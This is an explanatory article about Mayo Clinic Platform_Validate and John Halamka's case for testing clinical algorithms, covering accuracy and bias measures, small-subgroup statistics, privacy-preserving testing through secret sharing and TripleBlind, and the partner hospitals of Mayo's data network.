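# John Halamka and Mayo Clinic Platform_Validate: testing clinical algorithms on hospital data

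## Halamka's case for testing clinical algorithms on Mayo data

Mayo Clinic Platform_Validate (Validate for short) is a service for testing clinical models, which are algorithms that use a patient's data to make a prediction or classification, such as whether a tumour is malignant. The company or research group that built a model submits it to Mayo Clinic Platform, the technology arm of the nonprofit Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. Mayo runs the model on past patients' records and reports its accuracy overall and for groups such as women or older people. Mayo announced Validate in 2022. Its chief advocate is the physician John Halamka, who argues that hospitals buy models without a good way to know whether the models will work on their own patients.

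Halamka is an emergency physician. He was chief information officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for more than 20 years and a professor at Harvard Medical School, and he joined Mayo as president of the platform on 1 January 2020, according to Mayo Clinic News Network's *Dr. John Halamka named president of Mayo Clinic Platform*. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Our Team* page still listed him as president in July 2026, and a podcast listing, Practical AI in Healthcare's *Episodes*, gave him the same title at the end of November.

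*At the Edge of Possible* (2020), in Mayo Clinic Magazine, set out a four-part plan for the platform he took over: Gather, Discover, Validate and Deliver. Gather meant collecting patient records into one repository and de-identifying them, which means altering them until they meet a legal standard for low risk of identifying anyone. Under Discover, developers would build models from those records, which would stay under Mayo's control. Validate meant to "evaluate and certify quality, bias and accuracy of algorithms". Deliver meant getting the result to clinicians as they worked, which for Halamka means while the patient is still in the room. So the same records would be used both to build models and to test them.

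### How to score a model

When a model flags patients who probably have some condition, every patient falls into one of four cells once the true diagnoses are known. The numbers here are invented and describe 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) |
| Model does not flag the patient | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) |

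Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. It also depends on how common the condition is. At a hospital where 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 8 true cases and 99 false alarms, so its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%.

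Most models give each patient a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which patients are flagged. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) covers all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it misses errors of scale. If every predicted risk were halved, the AUC would stay the same. Calibration captures this kind of error by measuring how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20 in 100 should have the condition.

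Any of these figures can hide a difference between subgroups, the parts of the test population that share a trait such as age, sex, race or income. Suppose 80 of the 100 sick patients in the table belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority group. If the model catches 70 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 88% for the majority group and 50% for the minority group.

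External validation means testing a model on patients from an institution that did not supply its training data. If a developer trained a model on Mayo's records and Mayo then tested it on more of its own records, that would not be external validation.

Good scores on every measure tell a hospital only part of what it needs to know. In slides on evaluating AI in routine practice, Mayo Clinic (2025) put these measures under technical performance, the first of three stages. The second covers whether clinicians find the model usable and acceptable, and the third covers its effect on health and costs.

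### A million Scandinavian Lutherans

At a health technology conference in August 2021, Halamka illustrated his argument with a hypothetical model for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. He imagined building an excellent model from the records of "1 million Scandinavian Lutherans" and asked whether it would work in Spain. He answered that algorithms "are only as good as the underlying training data", according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI Success in Healthcare Requires Transparency, Public-Private Partnership* (2021). The imaginary dataset is enormous but lacks variety, and adding more records from the same population would not fix that. Testing the model on records the developer had held back from that dataset would not reveal the problem either, because a pattern peculiar to the population would hold in those records too.

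A buyer in Spain could in principle find this out, but Halamka complained that developers do not publish the figures needed to do so. The tools for producing those figures were also missing. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic's Halamka on the 'Perfect Storm' for Innovation Around AI* (2021), he told the audience that he had asked Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, whether he could download something to measure an algorithm's bias, a dataset's variety or the fairness of a patient's treatment, and the answer was no each time.

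His remedy was a "nutrition label" giving the race, ethnicity, gender, geography, income and education of the people in the training data, along with a statistical measure of how well the model works for a given population. A doctor could then judge whether the model suited a particular patient. Halamka thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, could judge safety but was the wrong body to judge efficacy or bias. He looked to a collaboration of government, universities and industry for that work. He offered Mayo's ECG model for detecting a weak heart pump as an example of the openness he wanted. By his account, it had an AUC of 0.93 on past records and 0.92 when Mayo tested it prospectively, on new patients, with results broken down by race, ethnicity, age and gender.

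There is some reason to worry that an ECG model trained on a narrow population will fail elsewhere. Researchers trained models to guess from an ECG whether a person identified as Black or White. One of them explained in Mass General Brigham's *Leveraging AI to Detect Race via Electrocardiograms* that they had concluded everyday medical data carry "hidden signals" linked to social realities. A model could pick up such signals without anyone intending it. However, *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* describes a model for the same weak-pump condition as Mayo's. Its researchers pretrained the model on 983,200 ECGs, then varied the demographic make-up of the data they used to teach it the diagnosis, and performance held up. The large and diverse pretraining data may have protected the model, so the study is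 not quite comparable to the Lutheran case.

These findings seem to me to favour the test results on Halamka's label over the description of the training data. If a skewed training set only sometimes does harm, a buyer can find out whether it has done so only by testing the algorithm, not by reading a list of who was in the training set.

### The 2022 proposal

Halamka had already submitted a formal proposal along these lines to the journal *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in May 2021, some two months before the talk, and it appeared in April 2022. He had two co-authors, Paul Cerrato, a research analyst at the platform, and Michael Pencina, vice dean for data science at Duke University's medical school. Cerrato, Halamka and Pencina (2022), in *A proposal for developing a platform that evaluates algorithmic equity and accuracy*, began with the thinness of the evidence. They had found only five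 randomised trials of machine learning in patient care, and nine other prospective studies. They also drew on a 2021 analysis by Wu and colleagues of 130 AI devices that the FDA had approved:

- For 126 of them, the evidence came only from retrospective studies, which use records of past patients.
- None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study.
- For 93, there was no report of testing at more than one site.
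- For 59, there was no mention of how many patients were in the test.
- Only 17 came with any discussion of a demographic subgroup.

Some of these figures count only what developers disclosed, so a few of the missing tests may have been done but not published. That hardly matters to a hospital deciding what to buy.

Cerrato and colleagues also gave examples of models going wrong. When researchers used machine learning to find risk factors for *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, the ten strongest factors at one hospital were quite different from the ten strongest at another. Chest X-ray models trained on data with a 25 to 75 gender imbalance did worse on the under-represented gender. A warning system from the records company Epic produced so many false alerts as the pandemic changed the mix of patients that its users had to switch it off.

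Their best-known case gives the label only limited support. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial model for identifying patients who needed extra care, using data on 43,539 white and 6,059 Black patients. At any given risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. The model used a year's healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients had lower costs, possibly because they had less access to care. Neither a label showing the racial mix of the data nor a test that treated cost as the correct answer would have exposed this problem. To find it, a tester had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

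The proposal includes a sample label for an invented product, RadiologyIntel, which helps doctors read abdominal scans. The label lists where and when the training data came from, the ethnic and gender mix, the type of algorithm, the size of the training and validation sets, the product's FDA status and the published studies behind it. It also warns users to stop using the product if performance or the patient population shifts markedly. It gives an overall AUC of 0.85 and an accuracy of 75%, but leaves sensitivity and specificity blank and omits calibration. Under bias, it names two software tools but gives no results from either. The authors reasonably called the label a simplified starting point, but a doctor could not learn from it how well RadiologyIntel works for Black patients or for women, which is roughly what Halamka asked for in his talk.

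They considered a label, a service like the magazine *Consumer Reports* that would compare competing products, and a mixture of the two. The service would ideally have a network of health systems where models could run on shared data. In every case, they wanted common criteria, "multiple testing labs" and several separate certifying bodies that would use the labs' results. They called checking the make-up of a dataset a "bare minimum standard" and acknowledged that accuracy within each subgroup would not guarantee that each subgroup benefited, because that depends on how a hospital uses the predictions.

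### From proposal to product

In August 2022, four months after the proposal appeared, Halamka and Cerrato's *Changing the Future of Health Care with the Right AI Validating Tools* presented Validate as a product that "helps measure" sensitivity, specificity, AUC and bias. Halamka and Cerrato asked readers to imagine a developer whose model predicts, before surgery, whether a pancreatic mass is malignant. Validate would run the model against a large dataset, and the results would help clinicians decide whether to use it. The following month, *Addressing racial disparities in surgical care with machine learning*, by Halamka, Bydon and colleagues (2022), described Validate in much the same way, using a hypothetical model for appendicitis. Both articles said that the service speeds a model's adoption and makes it easier to meet regulators' requirements, but neither named a model for which it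 had done so.

Mayo made bolder claims for Validate in the formal announcement on 10 November 2022. Validate now "confirms the efficacy and credibility" of new algorithms and ensures that they are fit for purpose, according to Mayo Clinic News Network's *By eliminating bias in AI models and offering access to deidentified data*. The nutrition label returned in an improved form, as the report would show how a model performs across racial, gender and socioeconomic groups, which the RadiologyIntel sample had not done. Mayo also called itself an "independent third-party source". The proposal had involved many labs and separate certifiers, but here one institution supplied the data, ran the test and, by its own description, certified the result.

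It is unclear from Mayo's public pages whether it still sells Validate under that name, or has renamed it, folded it into a broader offering or retired it. In December 2025 Mayo Clinic Platform still had a product page for Validate, with a sales contact and the claim that it was the "first and only product in the industry" of its kind. By August 2026, in its general overview, *Our Platform*, the company offered to "validate solutions against real patient populations" and promised continuous validation with new data, but did not mention Validate by name. That same month PGxAI announced that its prescribing software had become a "Qualified Solution" on the platform, as reported by Pennic (2026) in *PGxAI Announces Andromeda Precision Prescribing Platform Is Qualified on Mayo Clinic Platform*. It is unclear from that title alone whether the software was tested with Validate.

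## What a Platform_Validate test measures and what it can say about bias

### From submission to report

A developer who wants a Validate test starts by answering onboarding questions and packaging the model, which generally means bundling its code with any other software it needs to run on someone else's computers. Mayo's staff do most of the remaining work. The longest stage, which Mayo Clinic Platform calls "model-data analysis", can take two to three weeks. Mayo then runs the model, and how long that takes depends on the model's complexity. Software analyses the output and produces the report, and Mayo offers help interpreting the results.

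Mayo does not explain publicly what happens during those two to three weeks, but Halamka's hypothetical model for judging pancreatic masses before surgery gives some idea. Halamka and Cerrato suggest its inputs might include demographics, earlier diagnoses and a family history of cancer. To test this model, someone would presumably have to find past patients who had such a mass, locate each input in their records and decide what counts as the right answer, such as a pathologist's finding after surgery. These choices affect what the scores mean. For instance, if the test includes only patients who had surgery, it leaves out everyone whose doctors thought the mass was harmless, and the scores may not hold for them.

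Once the report is ready, the developer can work with Mayo to publicise the scores. The Australian company Echo IQ did so for EchoSolv HF, its software for detecting heart failure from echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). Echo IQ's *Validation study for EchoSolv HF completed at the Mayo Clinic* (2025) reported a sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of 91.0% on about 17,000 scans. The announcement did not include margins of error, subgroup results or the number of patients who had heart failure. Without that number, readers cannot work out what share of the flagged patients were false alarms.

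In *How Do You Construct a Safe, Effective Algorithm?*, Halamka, Cerrato and Makhni put Validate at the fifth step of a model's development, which they call the "algorithmic audit". By then the developer has chosen a problem, obtained data and trained the model. The later steps are addressing the question of FDA clearance, integrating the model into a hospital's systems, persuading clinicians to use it, and monitoring it.

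Mayo also runs a broader review, called qualification, for products it offers to hospitals through a catalogue. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Selecting solutions*, physicians, data scientists and informaticians examine a product's intended use, clinical and algorithmic performance, regulatory status, security and compatibility with other systems. They summarize their findings in a standard report for users and repeat the review periodically. Healthcare IT News' *Mayo Clinic Platform launches accelerator Solutions Studio* listed a Validate assessment and the qualification process as separate benefits for developers. A "Qualified" badge therefore doesn't prove that a product has undergone a Validate test. The qualified products in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Solutions Catalog* include a nurse staffing marketplace and a medical debt recovery service, for which sensitivity and specificity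 would make little sense.

### What the report contains

Mayo has published a sample report, and Halamka and colleagues list its main measures as sensitivity, specificity, AUC, positive predictive value and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged people who do not have the condition). The predictive values are a useful addition to the measures Halamka and Cerrato named in 2022. The bias section covers age, demographics, ethnicity and "other relevant features" of the data.

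MedTech Dive gave a longer list of subgroup traits: age, behavioral health, ethnicity, family history, menopause and obesity. Menopause and family history look like traits chosen for a particular model, perhaps one for breast cancer, so the list may vary from test to test. It omits race, gender and socioeconomic status, which Mayo Clinic News Network promised at the launch. Actual reports may well include them, since MedTech Dive offered its list only as examples.

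Calibration does not appear in any of these descriptions. That is a serious omission by the standard that Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, set after reviewing 32 measures. They considered four things essential to report:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition

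Mayo's descriptions mention only the AUC. The actual reports may contain more, but a hospital cannot count on it.

Relying on AUC can be dangerous because it misses errors of scale. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If someone divided all of its probabilities by 100, its AUC would stay the same, but doctors following the model would advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation.

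Net benefit accounts for the fact that a missed cancer and a needless operation are rarely equally bad. Doctors often use a cut-off of 10% for the ovarian model, which amounts to accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for each cancer that gets the right operation. Clinicians from different countries preferred cut-offs from 5% to 40%. Sensitivity depends on the cut-off, but Mayo's public descriptions do not explain who chooses it for a Validate test. They also do not mention confidence intervals, the number of patients in each subgroup, or how large a gap has to be before Mayo calls it bias.

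### Small subgroups

Suppose Mayo tests the pancreatic model on a large subgroup and a small one (the numbers here are invented). In the large subgroup, 900 patients have cancer and the model catches 810 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. In the small subgroup, 20 patients have cancer and the model catches 16, a sensitivity of 80%. The model may be worse for the small subgroup, or the gap may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 88 to 92% for the large subgroup and from about 58 to 92% for the small one. Even if the true sensitivity were 90% in both, the model would catch 16 or fewer of the 20 cancers about 13% of the time.

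A test can just as easily miss a real gap. If the true sensitivity in the small subgroup were 80%, the model would still catch 18 or more of the 20 cancers about one time in five, and the report would show no shortfall. A tester needs about 200 cancers in each subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 80%, and nearly 700 for a difference between 90% and 85%. If 5% of the people in each subgroup have cancer, the tester needs about 4,000 people in each subgroup in the first case and nearly 14,000 in the second.

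Mayo advertises data on more than 10 million patients, but only a small fraction of them will ever have had a pancreatic mass, and fewer still will have every input the model needs. Some groups are also scarce at Mayo. PCORnet (2026), a US clinical research network, profiled the Mayo patients in its own data and found only 3% in the lowest socioeconomic quartile, compared with 39% in the highest. Those data may differ from the data behind Validate. In a test on 17,000 people, the size of Echo IQ's, 3% would be about 510. If a tenth of those had the condition, there would be 51 cases, and a measured sensitivity of about 90% would have an interval from roughly 79 to 96%.

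Other large medical datasets also have too few patients in some subgroups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a kidney injury dataset with 20,413 people, of whom 14,774 are White and only 508 Asian. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) started with more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions and compared how well two models predicted deaths in 158 subgroups. The main comparison used about 50,000 admissions. In nine subgroups, the difference between the models was statistically distinguishable from a preset minimum. But on the study's combined index, which also accounted for death rates, only patients with cardiac diagnoses gave a distinguishable result with adequate statistical power. Although the study compared two models rather than testing one for bias, a bias audit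 that divides its data into subgroups as small will also have too few patients.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a bias audit on synthetic patients so that they knew in advance which disparities were real. The number of statistically significant results for a trait, such as income, was only loosely related to the raw size of the gap, and more closely related to its size relative to the smallest gap the audit could detect for that trait. They point out that a clean result could mean that there is no disparity, that the audit looked at the wrong features, or that the subgroup was too small, and the printed output would look the same in each case. These results come from synthetic data, but the ambiguity would affect any report that leaves out sample sizes.

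Checking many subgroups also creates false alarms. If a model is equally accurate for everyone and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like bias. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) found that audits with a fixed cut-off for unfairness often flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size and marks a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to detect unfairness even if it exists. Mayo could similarly print "too few patients to tell" beside some results. This would be more accurate than a column of percentages, though less reassuring to a developer's customers.

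### Groups with different base rates

More data would not settle every question about bias. Suppose the pancreatic model has a sensitivity and specificity of exactly 90% in two subgroups, and Mayo has enough patients to be sure of it. In group A, 30% of the masses are malignant, compared with 5% in group B. These invented figures give the following results for every 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
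|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 300 | 50 |
| Cancers the model flags | 270 | 45 |
| Harmless masses the model flags | 70 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 32% |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but its positive predictive value is far lower in group B, where about two in three flagged patients do not have cancer. This is because cancer is less common in group B. The odds that a flagged patient has cancer are the odds before the test multiplied by sensitivity and divided by the false positive rate (1 minus specificity). The multiplier is 90/10, or 9, for both groups, but the starting odds are 30 to 70 in group A and 5 to 95 in group B.

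To raise group B's positive predictive value to 79% without missing more cancers, the developer would have to cut that group's false positive rate from 10% to about 1.2%. A patient with a harmless mass would then be about eight times as likely to get a false alarm in group A as in group B. As long as the base rates differ and the model raises some false alarms, it cannot have the same sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value in both groups.

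Calibration conflicts with equal error rates in a similar way. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain that a model that fits the data well for each subgroup will be well calibrated for each, but will not generally have the same sensitivity and specificity in all of them, since one subgroup may have more borderline cases. They therefore consider equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness. They suggest that testers state their assumptions about why the groups differ, and supplement the ordinary comparison with one that weights patients to make the groups more alike.

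A tester can still choose between the measures by asking what happens to a patient when the model is wrong. Roy and colleagues do this for several uses of prediction models. For a sepsis alarm, they prioritize avoiding missed cases, because delays in treatment can kill. For a model that predicts death in intensive care, they also worry about false positives, which could lead doctors to discuss end-of-life decisions with the family of a patient who would have survived.

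For a pancreatic mass, missing a cancer and operating needlessly are both grave errors. Suppose surgeons judge that one needless operation does as much harm as one justified operation does good. Net benefit is then the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, divided by the number of patients. This is 0.20 in group A (270 minus 70, over 1,000) and −0.05 in group B (45 minus 95, over 1,000). Operating on nobody has a net benefit of zero, so for group B the model would be worse than no surgery, despite a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If the surgeons thought a missed cancer was much worse than a needless operation, the model could be worth using in both groups. A bias report that compared only sensitivity and specificity would not show that net benefit differs between the groups or that it depends on how surgeons weigh the two errors.

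### When the recorded outcome is skewed

All of these calculations assume that the records contain the right answer. In the 2022 article that introduced Validate, Halamka and Cerrato gave an example of how this assumption might fail. A model might predict hospital readmission from how much health care a patient has used. But people of colour and poorer people tend to have less access to care, so they use less than their health warrants.

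The skewed quantity does the most harm when it is also the outcome the model predicts, because a tester will then use it to score the model's predictions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined such a model, which predicted cost. Its forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995.

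Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem when they looked at illness instead. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Equally ill Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients, so an accurate forecast of cost would necessarily understate their needs. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data, without race as an input, to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

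A cancer diagnosis is a much better outcome to predict than cost, but some people with cancer are never diagnosed. Suppose 100 people in a subgroup have pancreatic cancer and doctors have diagnosed only 80, because the other 20 never had the right scan or biopsy. If the model flags 72 of the 80 and none of the 20, its measured sensitivity is 90% but its true sensitivity is 72%. Pfohl and colleagues warn that errors of this kind can be impossible to detect from the data alone, so the tester has to know something about how the records came to be incomplete.

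People can catch such problems by asking whether a model's measures are realistic proxies for patients' outcomes or needs. That question is on an 11-question checklist, described by Halamka and Cerrato, that researchers at Johns Hopkins University used on four readmission models. Mayo's onboarding questions or its review of a product's intended use might also check this, but the automated part of a Validate test, as Mayo describes it, could not.

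### The promise of a model "free of bias"

On its product page, Mayo Clinic Platform tells developers that the report will reassure them and their customers that their model is "effective, accurate, and free of bias". No test of this kind can show that a model is free of bias, because a subgroup may be too small to judge, the model may be fair by one measure and unfair by another, and the outcome itself may be skewed. Mayo also promises this reassurance before anyone has run the model, which is strange, and does not say publicly what score counts as a pass or what happens to a model that does badly. Mayo makes a much more defensible claim elsewhere on the page, where it says that Validate evaluates a model's "susceptibility to bias".

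Mayo is far more cautious in its catalogue of qualified products, where it disclaims any warranty of their accuracy or fitness for a particular purpose. Such disclaimers are routine, and this one covers the catalogue rather than Validate reports, but a hospital should probably give it more weight than the slogan. Mayo could reasonably state in a Validate report that it found no gap in sensitivity above 5 points in the subgroups with enough cases to show one, and then name the subgroups that were too small.

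Mayo argued at the launch that transparency would help to reduce bias, and an imperfect report may well be better than none. Most of the FDA-approved devices in the analysis that Cerrato and colleagues cited came with no discussion of subgroups. A hospital with a report on the pancreatic model would at least learn that the model had missed 4 of 20 cancers in the small subgroup. The hospital could then ask for more data, or have doctors recheck patients in that subgroup whom the model had cleared.

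This is a good argument for reports that show gaps between subgroups and the number of patients in each. It is weaker for a report that finds no gaps between small subgroups, because that might persuade a hospital to stop looking for a problem. Hospitals also need to see the subgroup results to use them. Anyone relying on Echo IQ's announcement would know the overall sensitivity to a tenth of a percentage point, but not whether it was the same for women and men.

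## How models are tested without moving patient records: data behind glass

A tester with too few patients in a subgroup can look for more at other hospitals. But hospitals are wary of sending out patient records, and developers are wary of handing over models they hope to sell. Mayo addresses both concerns with "data behind glass", its name for controls that let outsiders analyse de-identified records but not remove them. Halamka described an early version in January 2020, in Mayo Clinic Platform's *A New Model for Sharing Insights While Protecting Privacy*. Mayo would develop its de-identification software in one sealed computing environment, run it in a second, and move the de-identified records to a third. Partners could bring their own software into the third environment and take out only their results.

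### What outsiders can see

By 2023 Mayo had extended the idea to other hospitals through Platform_Connect, a network whose members make their de-identified data available under similar controls. According to *Data Behind Glass*, a white paper Mayo Clinic Platform published that year, each hospital keeps its records on its own systems, in a format that all the members share. The shared format matters because gathering data is the slow part. *Accelerating AI innovation in healthcare* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which Halamka co-wrote, estimates that a researcher who knows the format needs about a week to collect the structured records of 15,000 patients. Training and running a model on them then takes about ten minutes.

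Experts certify that the records are de-identified under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. The techniques include hashing and date-shifting. Hashing turns an identifier, such as a record number, into a code that is hard to reverse. The same number always gives the same code, so a patient's visits stay linked. Date-shifting moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. A scan on 3 March and an operation on 17 March might become 22 January and 5 February, which hides the real dates but keeps the 14-day gap.

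Removing names and dates may not protect a patient's identity if the remaining details are unusual. Mayo settled on a "bin size" of 10 for its own records, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Case Study* (2022), which drew on interviews with Halamka and a colleague. With that bin size, a record could belong to any of 10 people in the database. An outsider who knew a patient's age, sex and home region, say, would have a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right record. But if all 10 people had the same cancer, the outsider would learn the diagnosis without identifying the record. The rule presumably covers only details that an outsider is likely to know, since a full set of lab results would single out almost anyone.

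Clinical notes were harder to de-identify because Mayo had to catch phrases such as "this senator" and phone numbers typed in unusual ways.

A customer who is building a model can look at individual de-identified records but cannot take them away. Mayo reviews the customer's code, blocks imports and exports of data, and forbids customers from trying to re-identify anyone or combining the records with other data. Only aggregated results may leave, and only if they meet a threshold that Mayo's de-identification experts review regularly.

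Mayo does not publish the threshold, and it is unclear whether Validate reports have to meet it too. If they do, it could hinder a bias test, because the subgroups that most need checking would be the most likely to disappear from the report. For example, the invented pancreatic model missed 90 cancers in a large subgroup and 4 in a small one. If the threshold were 10 patients, Mayo would have to withhold the 4. It would also have to withhold either the 90 or the overall total of 94, because anyone with both numbers could subtract to find the 4.

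### Testing compared with federated learning

Halamka and his co-authors often call this arrangement "federated". Strictly, federated learning is a way to train a model across several sites. Halamka, Cerrato and Krakowski explain in *Exploring a Federated Approach to Data Management* that each site trains the model on its own data and sends back only the updated weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions. A central server then combines them. If a hospital with 3,000 patients gets 0.40 for a weight and a hospital with 1,000 patients gets 0.60, the server might average the two in proportion to patient numbers, which gives 0.45, and send that back for another round.

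They say Connect works this way, and perhaps it does when customers train models on it. A Validate test is different because it uses a finished model whose weights stay fixed. The National Academy of Medicine uses the term even more loosely, to describe an enclave that held only Mayo's data.

Some test results are easy to combine across hospitals. If a model catches 90 of 100 cancers at one hospital and 40 of 50 at another, its overall sensitivity is 130 out of 150, or 87%. AUC is harder to combine because the overall figure also compares patients at different hospitals. Suppose a model gives every sick patient a score of 0.4 and every healthy one 0.2 at hospital A, but 0.9 and 0.6 at hospital B. The AUC is a perfect 1 at each hospital. But hospital A's sick patients score below hospital B's healthy ones, so with equal numbers in all four groups, the overall AUC is 0.75. Mayo's white paper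 does not specify how a report would handle this. Separate results for each hospital would be the most useful to a buyer because they would show how much the model's accuracy varies.

### Two ways to run a test

In the standard arrangement, the hospital keeps the records and the developer keeps the model. Software at each end exchanges encrypted information about parts of the data and the model. According to Mayo, neither side can view what the other holds, and the developer gets back a report on the model's performance. Mayo does not explain the cryptography, but a textbook method called secret sharing shows how this is possible.

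Suppose one step of a model multiplies a patient's lab value by a weight. The hospital holds the value, 7, and the developer holds the weight, 3.

1. A third computer, which sees neither number, gives the hospital a random number, 5, and the developer another, 10. It splits their product, 50, into two random parts and gives 20 to the hospital and 30 to the developer.
2. The hospital subtracts its random number from the lab value and sends the developer the result, 2. The developer does the same with the weight and sends the hospital −7.
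3. The developer works out 2 × 3 + 30 = 36. The hospital works out 5 × (−7) + 20 = −15.

The two results add up to 21, which is 7 × 3, although neither side has seen the other's number. In practice the random numbers come from a very large range, so the messages don't reveal either side's number. The two sides also must not combine their results until the end of the test, because a developer who learned that this step came to 21 could divide by 3 and recover the lab value.

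Each multiplication needs fresh random numbers, and a model that reads scans can need billions of multiplications. This slows the process, which may be one reason Mayo has a second arrangement. In "limited cases", the developer sends Mayo an encrypted copy of the model, and Mayo tests it, reports the results and destroys the copy. Mayo says that the model stays encrypted while Mayo has it and that Mayo never sees it.

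An ordinary computer cannot run an encrypted program without decrypting it. Mayo would have to either calculate with encrypted numbers, as in the example, or use a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that decrypts the model where the operators cannot see it. A developer should ask which method Mayo uses, because an enclave requires the developer to trust whoever built it as well as Mayo. A developer would also want to know how limited the "limited cases" are. Before a Validate test, developers package their models to run on someone else's computers, which seems to fit the second arrangement better than the first.

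### TripleBlind and "no decryption possible"

Mayo turned to TripleBlind, a company in Kansas City, Missouri, for software to do this. TripleBlind had raised $24 million in 2021 (Startland News, *TripleBlind posts $24M round as interest in its data privacy tech expands*, 2021). In January 2023 TripleBlind (2023), whose backers included Mayo, announced that its Privacy Builder software would let Validate test models "without exposing any intellectual property".

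Halamka and Cerrato made the boldest claim for the software in *Secure Computing Enclaves Move Digital Medicine Forward*, where they wrote that data "always remains one-way encrypted with no decryption possible". They also quoted TripleBlind's chief executive, Riddhiman Das, as saying that nobody could reconstruct the data.

Taken literally, this claim is odd, because encryption normally scrambles data so that someone with the key can unscramble it, and a scan that nobody could ever unscramble would be useless for most calculations. The claim makes more sense if TripleBlind uses something like secret sharing, which needs no decryption key because the two sides add their results together. Even then, whether anyone can reconstruct the data depends on what the software reveals at the end, as the division by 3 shows.

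Neither the article nor the announcement cites an outside test of the software, and there does not seem to be a published independent assessment. The software may be sound, but a hospital's security team could rely only on claims from the company that sells it and a customer that helped fund it.

It is also unclear whether Mayo still uses TripleBlind, or how much of the company is left. Craft's directory entry, *TripleBlind*, lists it as active, with $32.2 million in total funding. StartupBlink, another directory, lists 1 to 10 employees, which would be very few for a company with that much funding. Such listings are often out of date, so I would not rely heavily on either.

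### Hospitals that have joined, and hospitals whose data can be used

Hospitals have usually joined Connect long before anyone else could use their data. MedCity News (2022) reported that Mercy, a hospital group based in St. Louis, announced a 10-year alliance with Mayo in July 2022. In May 2024, Mayo Clinic announced that the two organizations could analyse each other's records. It opened Mercy's data to outside researchers and developers in February 2026. Mayo Clinic added Einstein Hospital Israelita in São Paulo and two other hospitals in May 2023, and described Einstein's data as "now available" more than three years later, on 30 July 2026.

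| Partner | Joined | Use of its data by others, as announced by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercy, United States | July 2022 | Mayo from May 2024; outside researchers and developers from February 2026 |
| Einstein, Brazil | May 2023 | Available from July 2026 |
| Sheba Medical Center, Israel | May 2023 | None confirmed |
| University Health Network, Canada | May 2023 | None confirmed |
| Seoul National University Hospital, South Korea | April 2024 | None confirmed |
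| SingHealth, Singapore | April 2024 | None confirmed; missing from 2026 lists of partners |
| UC Davis Health, United States | April 2024 | None confirmed; missing from 2026 lists of partners |
| Aga Khan University, Kenya | By February 2026 | None confirmed |

The April 2024 date comes from MedEdge MEA's *Mayo Clinic Platform expands the global footprint of its distributed data network* (2024). Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic Platform’s Federated Data Network Using OMOP Oncology Model* (2026) lists Aga Khan's health service as a partner, but Aga Khan University's *Mayo Clinic Platform Connect* gives no joining date.

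Mayo's public statements have not clearly distinguished between joining the network and having data ready to use. After the 2023 expansion, Halamka and Cerrato wrote in *One Data Network to Rule Them All* that each new partner "has contributed data" to the network. But in February 2026, Mayo still expected data from partners other than Mercy to become available later that year.

The membership count is uncertain. In both May 2024 and July 2026, Mayo reported eight members in seven countries on three continents. But the 2026 announcement names only seven members in six countries, and Kenya brings the number of continents to four. If SingHealth were the eighth member, the member and country counts would match, but the continent count still wouldn't. Mayo may have reused the 2024 wording.

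This bears on the question Halamka raised with his example of Scandinavian Lutherans. A developer who wants to know whether a model works outside the United States may now be able to test it on data from Brazilian patients. Mayo has not confirmed that developers can also use data from Israeli, Canadian, Korean or Kenyan patients.

### How much data there is

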